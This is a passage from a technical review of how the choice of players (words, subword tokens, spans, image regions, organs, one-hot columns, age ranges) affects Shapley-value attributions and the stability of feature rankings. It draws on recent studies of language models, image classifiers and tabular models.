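An audit can use players of several sizes at once, as Mohammadi's study of personas does. A persona is a description of the respondent that comes before the question, such as "You are a consumer." Each sentence of the persona is one player, and so is each word of the question.

That four-word sentence lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562 but received about 1% of the prompt's credit. A two-sentence description of a budget-conscious consumer raised the probability to almost 1 and received 12.6%. Mohammadi explains that a persona changes how the model responds to the flights, so the persona's own credit understates its effect. Within the question, the attributes' share of the credit rose from 21.2% without a persona to 33.5% with the first persona and 45.8% with the second.

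The choice of players also affects the persona's share. Suppose the persona is a sentence whose four words are useful only together. As a single player, it gets one share of their interactions with the question, instead of the four it would get if each word were a player. Opposing effects within the sentence can also cancel. The persona's share might therefore be higher than 1% if the auditor divided it as finely as the question, but the auditor would have to run that version to find out how much higher.

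Adding a word to a prompt makes the scores before and after hard to compare. When Mohammadi inserted "only" before "$200" in Muse Glimmer's prompt, the price's score fell from 0.19 to 0.07 and "only" received 0.07. Their combined score was lower than the price's original score, even though the insertion made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight. The new prompt has 50 players and its reference has an extra underscore, so the two sets of scores add up to different totals. Mohammadi reports both sets but doesn't treat the difference between them as the effect of the word.

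The direct effect of "only" wasn't stable either. Mohammadi added it to all 1,024 versions of the question that the ten wording and formatting edits can produce. It raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The original wording was among the 347, so an auditor who tested it alone would have missed that the cue more often had the opposite effect.

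### Words and subword tokens

The model's own tokens divide text more finely than words do. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compares tokens with words in models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. One run takes a fraction of a second, so testing hundreds of coalitions for each input is practical.

The comparison uses Tev1-0.8B, a small model from Together AI, and 100 inputs from two tasks. In the first task, e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the second, it decides how urgently a fictional patient needs care. Each task has a three-way question and a yes-or-no question. The players are either whole words or subword tokens, which may be fragments of a medical term or of a blood-pressure reading such as "68/40". To score a whole word, the explainer merges its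 tokens into one player and removes them together, rather than adding up their separate scores.

Delaunay removes an absent player either by deleting it or by replacing it with a mask marker. The main test is *comprehensiveness*, which is how far the probability of the model's answer drops when the highest-scoring players disappear. It averages the drop after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of players, and a larger drop counts as a more faithful explanation. The results for KernelSHAP were:

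| Task and question | Words, deleted | Subwords, deleted | Words, masked | Subwords, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three-way | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.466 | 0.452 |
| Patient urgency, three-way | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.426 | 0.441 |
| Patient urgency, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.341 | 0.340 |

In these tests, the choice between deletion and masking mattered more than the choice between words and subwords. Results for words and subwords differ by at most 0.016. The difference between deletion and masking is larger in every row, reaching 0.10 on the yes-or-no e-SNLI question for both words and subwords.

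Delaunay also measures *sufficiency*, the drop in probability when only the highest-scoring players remain. Lower is better. For KernelSHAP with deletion, sufficiency was 0.260 for words and 0.275 for subwords on the three-way e-SNLI question, and −0.065 for words and −0.042 for subwords on the three-way urgency question. Negative values mean that the model was more confident when given only the top-scoring pieces than when given the whole note. Delaunay summarises the word and subword results as within 0.03 of each other for all five methods tested, but two sufficiency results for other methods differ by slightly more, 0.036 and 0.037, and some results for random rankings differ by more than that. The differences between words and subwords are still small compared with the gap between a real explanation and a random one.

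The comparison may slightly favor subwords. Removing random subwords does more damage than removing the same percentage of random words, probably because the removals affect more words and leave broken fragments. On the three-way e-SNLI question with deletion, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.195 for words and 0.226 for subwords. KernelSHAP beat them by 0.463 for words and 0.436 for subwords, and its advantage was also smaller for subwords on the other three questions. Estimation error may explain part of this difference, since KernelSHAP is limited to 512 coalitions for either unit but has more players to score when the units are subwords.

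Two rankings can be equally faithful and still differ. Suppose an emergency note mentions both a seizure and very low blood pressure. One ranking might put the seizure first and the other the blood pressure, yet removing the top few players from either could lower the probability by the same amount. Delaunay's results support using words to find text that drives the model's answer, but they don't show that a word's rank would match the combined rank of its tokens.

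Estimating Shapley values twice for the same game doesn't reproduce a ranking perfectly. On ten inputs, Delaunay compared KernelSHAP's rankings from 512 coalitions with those from 1,024. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for the three-way questions and 0.81 for the yes-or-no questions. A comparison of rankings between units would have to allow for at least this much noise.

A "word" feature can also be smaller than a reader expects. In the explanation of one emergency note, "68" and "40" are separate features, although they are two halves of one blood-pressure reading. Mohammadi avoids this kind of split for prices and travel times by keeping a value and its unit together.

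A different experiment by Delaunay does test rankings, by planting code words whose importance is known in advance. The model is told to classify a note as needing immediate care if it contains either of two code words, and the note contains both. A good ranking should put these two words first. In 28 tests, KernelSHAP placed both at the top every time. Ranking by left-out effects put only 71% of the code words there, because removing one leaves the other to trigger the rule. When any of three code words was enough, KernelSHAP again placed all of them at the top, while ranking by left-out effects put 64% there.

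These tests used whole words as players. Repeating them with tokens, and with larger phrases around the code words, would show whether the right answer still ranks first. This would be more informative than another comparison of average drops in probability, because an auditor would know which ranking to expect.

### Larger units for longer inputs

Scoring every word of an article or a contract takes a lot of computation, and a reader may not want thousands of scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes MExGen, which starts with large units and divides only the most important ones further. It can go from paragraphs to sentences, then phrases, then words. A grammar parser finds the phrases, and the analyst can exclude text such as punctuation or the system prompt.

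MExGen drops each unit whole, so it merges the features inside it. It can use units of different sizes at once. In one example, a model uses a two-sentence biography to answer where the singer Beyoncé was born. The first sentence stays a single unit, while the second is split into "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and a final phrase about her rise to fame. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer three ways to score the units: the effect of leaving each one out, a version of the regression method LIME, and a local version of the Shapley value.

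If a sentence's score is the effect of leaving it out, dividing the second sentence can't change the score of the first, because removing the first sentence produces the same text either way. Its Shapley score can change, because the first sentence may share an interaction with several pieces of the second. Shapley scores from different levels of the search therefore can't always be ranked together.

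Starting with large units can also miss influential phrases. If a sentence contains one phrase that strongly supports the output and another that strongly opposes it, the sentence can score near zero, and the method won't divide it further. An auditor looking for a hidden influence should at least divide a sample of the low-scoring paragraphs too.

Long outputs make the value function harder to define. When a model returns only text, MExGen scores a shortened input by how closely the new output resembles the original. In the Beyoncé example, shortening the biography changed the answer from "She was born and raised in Houston" to "She was born in Houston", and the score fell from 1.0 to 0.4. The new answer is equally correct, so the words "and raised" can receive credit for affecting how an answer is phrased, even if they don't affect whether it is right.

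Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated MExGen on summarization and question answering, using automated tests and human judges. They report that its explanations were more faithful than the alternatives, including language models' explanations of their own outputs. These results are evidence that MExGen finds influential text, but they don't test whether its ranking of sentences agrees with a ranking based on the words in them.

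They also describe PartitionSHAP, an existing method that divides a long input into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. An auditor who then ranks the tokens will find ties that come from the segmentation and carry no information about the individual tokens. (PartitionSHAP is one of several text explainers built on Owen values.)

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose units by meaning. Their method, FeatureSHAP, divides a request for code into features such as the task description, a rule about upper and lower case, or a definition of which letters count as vowels. If the input is code, a feature can be a method's signature or a block of statements. FeatureSHAP includes or leaves out each feature as a whole, so it also merges the text within a feature into one unit. It scores each combination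 of features by how the output changes.

The argument for these units is practical. A developer who sees that a requirement received almost no credit can check whether the model ignored it or would have met it anyway. Scores spread over fragments of words don't show which requirement to check. Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 professionals who regularly program with language models, and the participants found the explanations meaningful and helpful for judging the output. This is evidence that large units are useful to readers, but not that they are the only reasonable way to divide credit.

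The second test by Vitale and colleagues checked whether irrelevant features receive low scores. They added such features to prompts and kept only the additions that left the model's output unchanged. FeatureSHAP gave these features negligible scores and separated them from the rest better than random scores, a language model's own attributions and token-level methods did. It was also faster and cheaper than the token-level methods.

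This test has a known answer, which makes it stronger than a general measure of faithfulness. But an unchanged output shows only that removing the added feature from the full prompt has no effect. The feature's correct Shapley value could still differ from zero, for example if an added sentence repeats a requirement already in the prompt. The test is therefore most convincing when the addition is unrelated to the task. It also doesn't show whether the relevant features would keep their ranking if the analyst divided them differently.

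## Evidence from image regions and table columns

A standard input to an image classifier has 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 possible players. A single pixel rarely changes the output, and analysts can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible coalitions, so they merge pixels into regions and score the regions. If a hidden pixel always gets the same fill colour, any two ways of dividing the image group the same pixels and share the same complete image and blank reference. In that case, choosing regions merges players, just as grouping words into spans does.

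### Superpixels

The simplest image regions are grid squares. Another kind is the *superpixel*, a connected patch of similar pixels found by an algorithm. The widely used SLIC algorithm starts from evenly spaced centres, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest in position and colour, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. Unlike grid squares, superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects.

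An early comparison used LIME, which scores image regions, called superpixels, by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on partly hidden images. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells, they measured how much the top-scoring region overlapped with an area a person had marked as relevant. The average overlap ranged from 0.52 with LIME's default superpixels to 0.98 with the best alternative. But they had tuned the alternatives to maximise this overlap, and tuning the default raised its overlap to 0.89, so a high overlap partly reflects the tuning rather than the network.

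### Segmentation compared with the attribution method

Studies that compare attribution methods often let each method use its own regions, so readers can't tell whether the method or the regions caused a difference in results. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied the two independently in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. They combined a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 SLIC superpixels with five ways of calculating the scores, several sampling schemes and three image classifiers. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using close to a billion model calls.

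The measure hides the image in equal steps, once starting with the least influential pixels and once with the most influential, and records the probability of the original class. The result is the average probability in the first run minus the average in the second, in percentage points. A good ranking keeps the probability high in the first run and makes it drop sharply in the second. The table omits one of the five calculations, which was not run with the better sampling schemes. PDA uses the average drop in output when a region is hidden, and RISE uses the average output when it is visible.

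| Regions | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Grid, scores blended near borders | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, scores blended near borders | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

With one score per region, switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the four calculations differ by about 1 point, so segmentation clearly matters more than the choice of calculation. With blended scores, the switch adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as the choice of calculation, so the evidence that segmentation matters more is marginal.

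The number of random samples mattered more than either, with the SHAP calculation averaging 6.8 points with 50 samples, 22.3 with 400 and 24.0 with several thousand. Using more regions also requires more samples. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) found that segmentation had the largest effect on the consistency of LIME explanations for document images, and that consistency fell as the number of regions grew.

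In the 2024 experiment, switching from a grid to SLIC involves some recoding as well as merging, because Pihlgren and Främling gave hidden regions soft edges. A pixel at the centre of a hidden region takes the fill colour, but one near the border stays partly visible, so moving the borders changes which pixels stay partly visible.

### Regions that follow the picture

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, between two versions of an explainer. One repeatedly halves the image into rectangles. The other uses a tree of regions, built by joining neighbouring pixels and then neighbouring patches, with a preference for pairs that vary little in colour. Both use the same fill colour and formula (the Owen value), and both use a limited number of model calls to split regions further.

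The comparison uses two kinds of measure. The first tracks the model's score as pixels are added to a blank image, most important first, and as they are removed from the complete image in the same order. The second measures how well the top-scoring pixels overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. On 574 ImageNet photographs, the tree did better on overlap and pixel removal, but the rectangles did slightly better on pixel addition.

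In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) ran both versions on five image collections and averaged the results over three classifiers. Higher scores are better when pixels are added, and lower scores are better when they are removed.

| Images | Adding: rectangles | Adding: tree | Removing: rectangles | Removing: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.280 | 0.175 |
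| Galaxies | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| Satellite images | 0.683 | 0.633 | 0.384 | 0.330 |
| Birds | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.280 | 0.292 |
| Tissue | 0.552 | 0.452 | 0.143 | 0.139 |

On four of the five collections, the rectangles score better on the adding test and the tree scores better on the removing test. Both results reverse on the bird images, although the gaps are small. An auditor would therefore have to choose a test before using scores to choose a partition.

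Prabhakaran and colleagues' own method beats both partitions on both measures for ImageNet, at 0.876 and 0.126. Its players are shapes that can be nested, and a pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is present. Pixels outside all the shapes always stay visible, so the reference isn't a blank image. The method changes the value function as well as the players, so its advantage can't be credited to better grouping alone.

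Rashid and colleagues also tested an artificial model whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. This model has no interactions, so merging and summing agree for every partition. The tree still scored better than the rectangles for the same budget because it reached the object's outline in fewer splits, whereas a rectangle that straddles the outline spreads its credit evenly over object and background. The tree can't have divided the credit between regions more correctly, since there was only one possible answer. Their convergence test supports this explanation, since the rectangles needed a much larger budget to get similar results.

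*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses a different tree. It starts from regions enclosed by detected edges and merges neighbours that the model scores similarly when each is shown alone. The partition therefore depends on the model as well as the picture. Zhou and colleagues want a region to count as evidence for a class whenever a region inside it does. Their proof that the tree achieves this assumes that a merged region's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores, which may not hold for a model with strong interactions.

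To test the role of segmentation, the O-Shap paper compares heatmaps made with no segmentation, a grid, SLIC and its own regions. It judges its own the most accurate and interpretable, but gives no numbers for this comparison. Its numerical results compare whole methods, and which one scores higher depends on the measure. O-Shap overlapped better with object outlines (0.338 against 0.278 for plain SHAP), but plain SHAP agreed better with the rectangular boxes drawn around objects (0.615 against 0.471).

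### Organs and regular cells in CT scans

In medical images, organs are natural candidates for players. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, explain a model that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans for radiotherapy. They compare three sets of players on eight scans: about nine whole organs, several hundred regular cells (supervoxels, the 3D version of superpixels), and regular cells cut wherever an organ boundary crosses them. They give hidden regions the value of air.

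The scores below come from removing the highest-ranked regions first and averaging the resulting drop in the model's output. They are adjusted for the size of the total effect, and higher scores are better.

| What the value function rewards | Whole organs | Regular cells | Cells cut at organ boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original outline | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Not marking anything outside that outline | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

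Regular cells rank first in one row and last in the other. Brioso and colleagues say the high score is partly because a regular cell can contain the target itself. If the target is the spleen, hiding it ruins the model's outline of the spleen but tells a doctor little about what else the model relied on. The researchers call comparisons based on these scores alone "not entirely fair".

The regular cells also differ from the organs in that they cover the background. The organ-based players leave it out, so tissue between the organs stays visible in every coalition. Comparing these two groupings therefore involves a different reference, and so recoding. Going from cut cells to whole organs is merging, because the pieces of an organ together make up that organ.

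This merger can hide useful differences within an organ. When Brioso and colleagues looked for the causes of false markings, they found that parts of a single organ could have scores of opposite sign. These scores can cancel in the organ's score, just as opposing phrases can cancel in a sentence's score.

### What a better faithfulness score leaves open

Like Delaunay's tests on text, tests that add or remove pixels don't check how credit is divided. Suppose a classifier, like the spam filter, gives a score of 1 only when three patches of equal size are all visible. The first patch gets 1/2 if the analyst merges the other two, but only 1/4 if the analyst merges it with the second and splits the pair's credit evenly. Hiding any patch brings the score to 0, so every ranking of the patches does equally well on the removal test.

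Overlap tests have a different weakness, which is that they assume the model uses the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct explanation highlights the water and scores badly. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge this for their test on faces, where a model may use much more than the glasses to decide whether someone wears glasses. They also asked 20 graduate students to rank explanations of four images. The tree's explanations came first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangles' in 6%, but the students were judging how helpful the maps looked, and a crisp outline can look helpful whether or not the model used the outlined region.

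All these tests can rule out a poor explanation. They can also help an auditor choose regions for a purpose such as finding a small part of an image that is enough to produce the model's answer. But a better test result for superpixels doesn't make the scores for squares wrong, any more than a score for "gift card" makes the score for "card" wrong.

### One-hot columns

In tables, the number of players often depends on how a programmer encoded the categories. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smoking, which one-hot encoding turns into two columns, "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation may then attribute a person's low cancer risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker.

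Suppose a model lowers the predicted risk by 1 for non-smokers under 50, and smoking status is stored in a "yes" column and a "no" column. We compute Shapley scores for a young non-smoker, using an older smoker as the reference. One version of the model uses only the "yes" column to identify non-smokers, while the other uses both columns. Real people each have a 1 in exactly one of the two columns, so both versions make the same predictions for all of them.

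| Player | Model reads one column | Model reads both columns |
|---|---|---|
| "smoker = yes" | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| "smoker = no" | 0 | −1/3 |
| Age | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| Smoking, columns summed | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Smoking, columns merged | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Summing the attributions of the two smoking columns makes smoking look twice as important as age in one version and equally important in the other. The difference comes entirely from impossible people whose smoking columns are both 1 or both 0. Merging the columns avoids these cases, so smoking and age tie in both versions.

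An analyst can merge the columns by giving the explainer the original table and encoding it inside the model's pipeline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) recommends this for audits. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, does the same with a census dataset, where 12 features become 106 columns. Scoring the columns separately would have given occupation alone 15 scores. Hwang and colleagues instead add up the scores of the race columns to estimate the total effect of race.

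### Dividing age into ranges

Replacing exact ages with ranges keeps "age" as one player and leaves the other players unchanged. The score for "age" can still change a great deal because the model receives different inputs.

KernelSHAP builds each test row by taking some columns from the person being explained and the rest from a reference person. If a rule replaces every age with the middle of its range, applying the rule before or after mixing the two people gives the same row. Patel uses this to show that explaining the model with age ranges is identical to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with reference people whose ages are also rounded. Patel checked this on 12 people and found no difference.

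Dividing age into ranges is recoding because it gives the model ages that appeared in none of the original coalitions, whereas merging only leaves some coalitions out. With three ranges of equal width in Patel's data, every age under 41.3 becomes 29.2. A 40-year-old applicant and a 25-year-old reference person then have the same age, so age can't change any row and its score is exactly zero, even though the model may treat 25-year-olds and 40-year-olds very differently.

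Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of 2018 census data from Virginia. They used ACS Income (46,144 people, eight features) to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and ACS Public Coverage (25,524 people, 16 features) to predict whether someone has public health insurance. For one person in the income data, they divided age into 12 ranges without changing the model. The size of age's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth among the features.

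Their most dramatic figures come from the income data, where age moved by as many as 20 places for some people and often fell three to five places where it had ranked first. These figures need careful interpretation because each way of representing age had its own newly trained model, so the shifts combine a change of input with a change of model. The income data also has only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only because the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. With one player per feature, the largest possible move would be seven places.

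Patel's experiment avoids both complications. It uses a fixed model, 12 players and 120 people, and divides age into three, five or ten ranges, each in two ways. In all six cases, age's score typically changed by 2.4 to 59 times the random variation between two runs. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. The rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979, and the same three features typically ranked highest. Even so, with three equal-width ranges, age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80% of people.

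In a side experiment, Patel retrained the model on the ranges, and the typical change in age's score was about twice as large as with the fixed model. Retraining probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The gap also exists partly because Hwang and colleagues' figure of 20 places is a maximum, while Patel's figures describe the typical person. An auditor who reports only the top three features could reasonably expect the list to stay the same after a change like Patel's, but an auditor who tells an applicant how much age counted against them couldn't expect that amount to stay the same.

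### Merging categories

Combining the racial categories "White" and "Black" recodes a single feature rather than merging two players into one. The categories are alternative values of that feature, and combining them removes the difference between two inputs. Suppose a model adds 2 to the score of White applicants and nothing for Black applicants, and the reference population is half White and half Black. Race then gets an attribution of +1 for a White applicant. If the analyst gives both groups the same code, race gets an attribution of 0 for everyone, although the model hasn't changed.

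Hwang and colleagues found this in real data. With the model fixed, combining White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero on Public Coverage. Grouping can also affect scores and rankings differently. In models retrained with two categories, White and everyone else, the average score of race fell only slightly, but the proportion of people for whom race ranked first fell sharply.

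They also show that someone who controls how the data is prepared could exploit this sensitivity to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

Checking the predictions would reveal little about how recoding changes the attributions. Hwang and colleagues measure *fidelity*, the percentage of people for whom the scores still add up to the model's original decision. In the experiments that keep the model fixed, fidelity was between 88.6% and 97.4% for age and at least 98% for race. By the efficiency property, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the recoded person and for the reference. High fidelity therefore mainly shows that recoding seldom changed the decision, and it doesn't measure how the credit was divided. If the model still receives the separate categories in use, a score near zero for the combined category can't show that the model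 treats White and Black applicants alike.

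## How stable the rankings are

When Patel divided age into three equal-width ranges, the ranking as a whole hardly changed, but age's position in it changed for most people. A rank correlation describes the whole list, so it can stay high when one feature moves, even though an auditor usually cares about a few places near the top. How stable a ranking looks therefore depends on the measure as well as on what changed between the two rankings.

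### Three measures of agreement

The *Spearman correlation* compares each player's position in two rankings. With n players and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a player's two positions. The *Kendall correlation* is the difference between the number of pairs of players that the two rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both correlations are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. *Top-k overlap* is the number of players that appear among the first k in both rankings, in any order.

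Suppose an auditor ranks ten words and then repeats the analysis with one choice changed. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| What happens to the ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Top-5 overlap | Same word first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first two words trade places | 0.99 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | No |
| The last five words reverse their order | 0.76 | 0.56 | 5 of 5 | Yes |

An auditor who reported only which word mattered most would have to change the report in the first case, even though the correlations there are nearly perfect, but not in the second. Auditors should therefore test the stability of the specific claim they report. If the claim is about which word ranks first, they should count how often the top-ranked word changes.

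Regrouping complicates all three measures. A list of 49 words and a list of ten spans have no items in common, so the auditor first has to express both rankings in terms of the same players, for instance by summing the word scores within each span and comparing that order with the order of the merged spans. Rankings of fewer players also overlap more by chance. Two random rankings of n players share k²/n of their top k on average, so their top fives share about 0.5 players when n is 49 and 2.5 when n is ten.

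### What more computation can remove

Two feature rankings for the same input can differ for several reasons, and only some of these are errors that more computation would reduce.

| Source | What differs between the two rankings | Does more computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions | Which coalitions the estimator happened to draw | Yes |
| Reference | The random draw of reference rows, or the auditor's choice of placeholder or population | Only the effect of the random draw |
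| Score scale | Whether v is a probability, log-odds or something else | No |
| Retraining | The model itself | No, if the auditor only computes each model's scores more exactly |
| Grouping | The players | No |

The score scale can reverse a ranking even when every score is exact. Suppose a model starts at 0 log-odds, and word c raises this to 3. Word a adds 1 log-odds, but only while c is absent, and word b adds 2, but only while c is present. Each condition holds in half of the orders, so a gets 0.5 and b gets 1.0. Now measure the same answers as probabilities. Without c, word a raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while with c, word b raises it only from 95% to 99%. Word a now gets 0.12 and b gets 0.02, so a ranks first. (In Mohammadi's flight questions, the same change left the ranking mostly intact.)

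Rankings can change with the random draw of reference rows, but drawing more rows reduces this instability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained a neural network on 30 measurements of breast tumours and computed its KernelSHAP scores 20 times, drawing new reference rows each time. They call a pair of features unstable if its *flip rate*, meaning how often its order reverses from run to run, exceeds 10%. With 50 reference rows, 47 of the 435 pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows only 18 were. When they trained 20 networks instead, 380 pairs were unstable. The random draw therefore affected the rankings much less than retraining did. Drawing more rows wouldn't help an auditor decide whether to use all patients or only healthy ones as the reference.

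### Sampling noise in long texts

In 2023, the usual practice for text was to run KernelSHAP with 25 to 2,000 sampled coalitions. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, tested whether this was enough for stable results. They computed token scores for 500 restaurant reviews (Yelp) and 500 sentence pairs (MNLI), using classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They ran each text with five random seeds, which changed only the sampled coalitions. The table gives the average agreement between two runs for each dataset.

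| Coalitions per text | Spearman, Yelp | Top-5 overlap, Yelp | Spearman, MNLI | Top-5 overlap, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |

With 200 coalitions, two explanations of the same model's prediction for the same review typically agreed on about one of the five most important tokens. Stability had already dropped clearly at 20 tokens and generally kept falling as the texts got longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the number of possible phrases grows quickly with length, so a limited sample often misses the coalitions in which an influential phrase is intact.

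Averaging over 25 random orders per text gave a Spearman correlation of 0.84 on the reviews, well above KernelSHAP's best, but a top-5 overlap of only 3.41, below KernelSHAP's best. An auditor would therefore choose a different estimator depending on which measure they used.

These figures are too old to serve as estimates of KernelSHAP's current error. Delaunay's 2026 rankings were far more repeatable, though they were for shorter inputs. The cause of the instability remains, because a better language model doesn't reduce the number of coalitions to sample for a text of the same length.

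### How much of a ranking to trust

A correlation between runs doesn't tell the auditor where in the list the order stops being reliable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure that does. They run the explainer many times on one input, so that each feature has a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and then measure how far apart two features' distributions p and q are:

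d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

This *attribution separability* is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The auditor picks a threshold, and the ranking is *k-stable* for the largest k such that every pair among the top k features has a separability at or above that threshold.

Suppose two words have average scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the distributions are normal, their separability is 0.81. Drawing four times as many samples halves the standard deviation and raises the separability to 0.98. But if the two words have exactly the same Shapley value, no number of samples will separate them, and their order in any given run is random.

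Crowding has a similar effect. When Conti and colleagues simulated adding features while keeping the true scores between 0 and 0.4, k fell because neighbouring scores moved closer together. This is one reason to expect a ranking of 49 words to be less repeatable than a ranking of ten spans with the same sampling effort.

The tests on real tables covered 50 rows from each of four datasets, with each row explained 50 times. For two of the datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical scores on every run, so its separability was 1 throughout. Its scores overlapped more on the other two, heart-disease records and mobile phones. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% of the heart-disease rows and 96% of the phones.

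Separability measures only repeatability. An explainer that gave every input the same list of distinct scores would get the highest possible k while explaining nothing. A high k is therefore necessary for trusting a ranking, but it is little evidence that the ranking is correct.

### A limit on what queries can reveal

A better estimator may not be enough to rank many small players reliably from a few hundred runs of the model. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) prove in *The Query Channel* that, under certain assumptions, no estimator can beat a certain limit. They treat the explanation as a message and each run of the model on a partly masked input as one use of a noisy channel.

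Suppose that exactly k of d players matter. There are C(d, k) possible sets of k players, so finding the right one takes log₂ C(d, k) bits of information. If a single run supplies at most c bits, then T runs supply at most Tc, and reliable identification requires

T ≥ log₂ C(d, k) / c.

Finding three relevant words out of 49 takes 14.2 bits of information, while finding three relevant spans out of ten takes 6.9. If each run supplied at most half a bit, the auditor would need at least 29 runs for the words and 14 for the spans. Estimating every player's score, as KernelSHAP does, is harder, and the number of runs has to grow at least in proportion to the number of players.

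If the number of model runs is fixed, the explanation can't be recovered once the input is divided too finely. Karakaya and Ercetin illustrate this, with a limit of 300 runs, using a photograph of an astronaut and an artificial model that sums the brightness of the face and adds some noise. With far fewer than 150 regions, the recovered map matched the face well. The match worsened quickly as the number of regions approached and passed 150, and it was nearly gone around 300.

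The theorem rules out a reliable explanation only when the budget is too small. Its proof describes the answers as a weighted sum of the players present, plus noise, and counts interactions as noise even though they aren't random. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, an auditor with few enough players can run every coalition and get exact Shapley values, interactions included. Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that the theorem's limit also affects token scores, but they haven't tested this.

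Sampling error is therefore a practical reason for an auditor to use larger players, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones. Before blaming a changed ranking on the switch from words to spans, the auditor can repeat the word analysis with a new seed to see how much the ranking changes from sampling alone.

### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

An exact ranking can still change when the developer retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues study *global* importance, which is the average absolute score of a feature over many inputs. They write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f, and define three properties of a ranking:

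- **Faithful.** The ranking is faithful to model f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable.** The ranking doesn't depend on the model, so one fixed order applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete.** For every two features, the ranking puts one above the other, so it has no ties.

Suppose that the training procedure can produce two models that disagree about some pair of features, with j more important in f and k more important in f′. Then no ranking can have all three properties. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say j. A stable ranking keeps j above k for f′ as well. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking starts with k. ∎

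The proof is short because it assumes that such pairs of models exist. To show that they do, Caraker and colleagues consider two correlated columns that play interchangeable roles in the data. If a trained model gives the two columns different importances, swapping them wherever the model uses them produces an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. A training procedure that treats all columns alike is equally likely to produce either model, so each column has an even chance of ranking above the other.

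Gradient boosting tends to favour one of two correlated columns over the other. It builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors that the earlier trees left. Once a tree has used one of the columns, most of what the other could have contributed is gone, so later trees use the first column more. In an idealised version with correlation ρ, the favoured column gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, or 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. In simulations with the simplest trees, the favoured column appeared about twice as often as the other at ρ = 0.9. Random forests don't have this bias, because their trees don't build on one another, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

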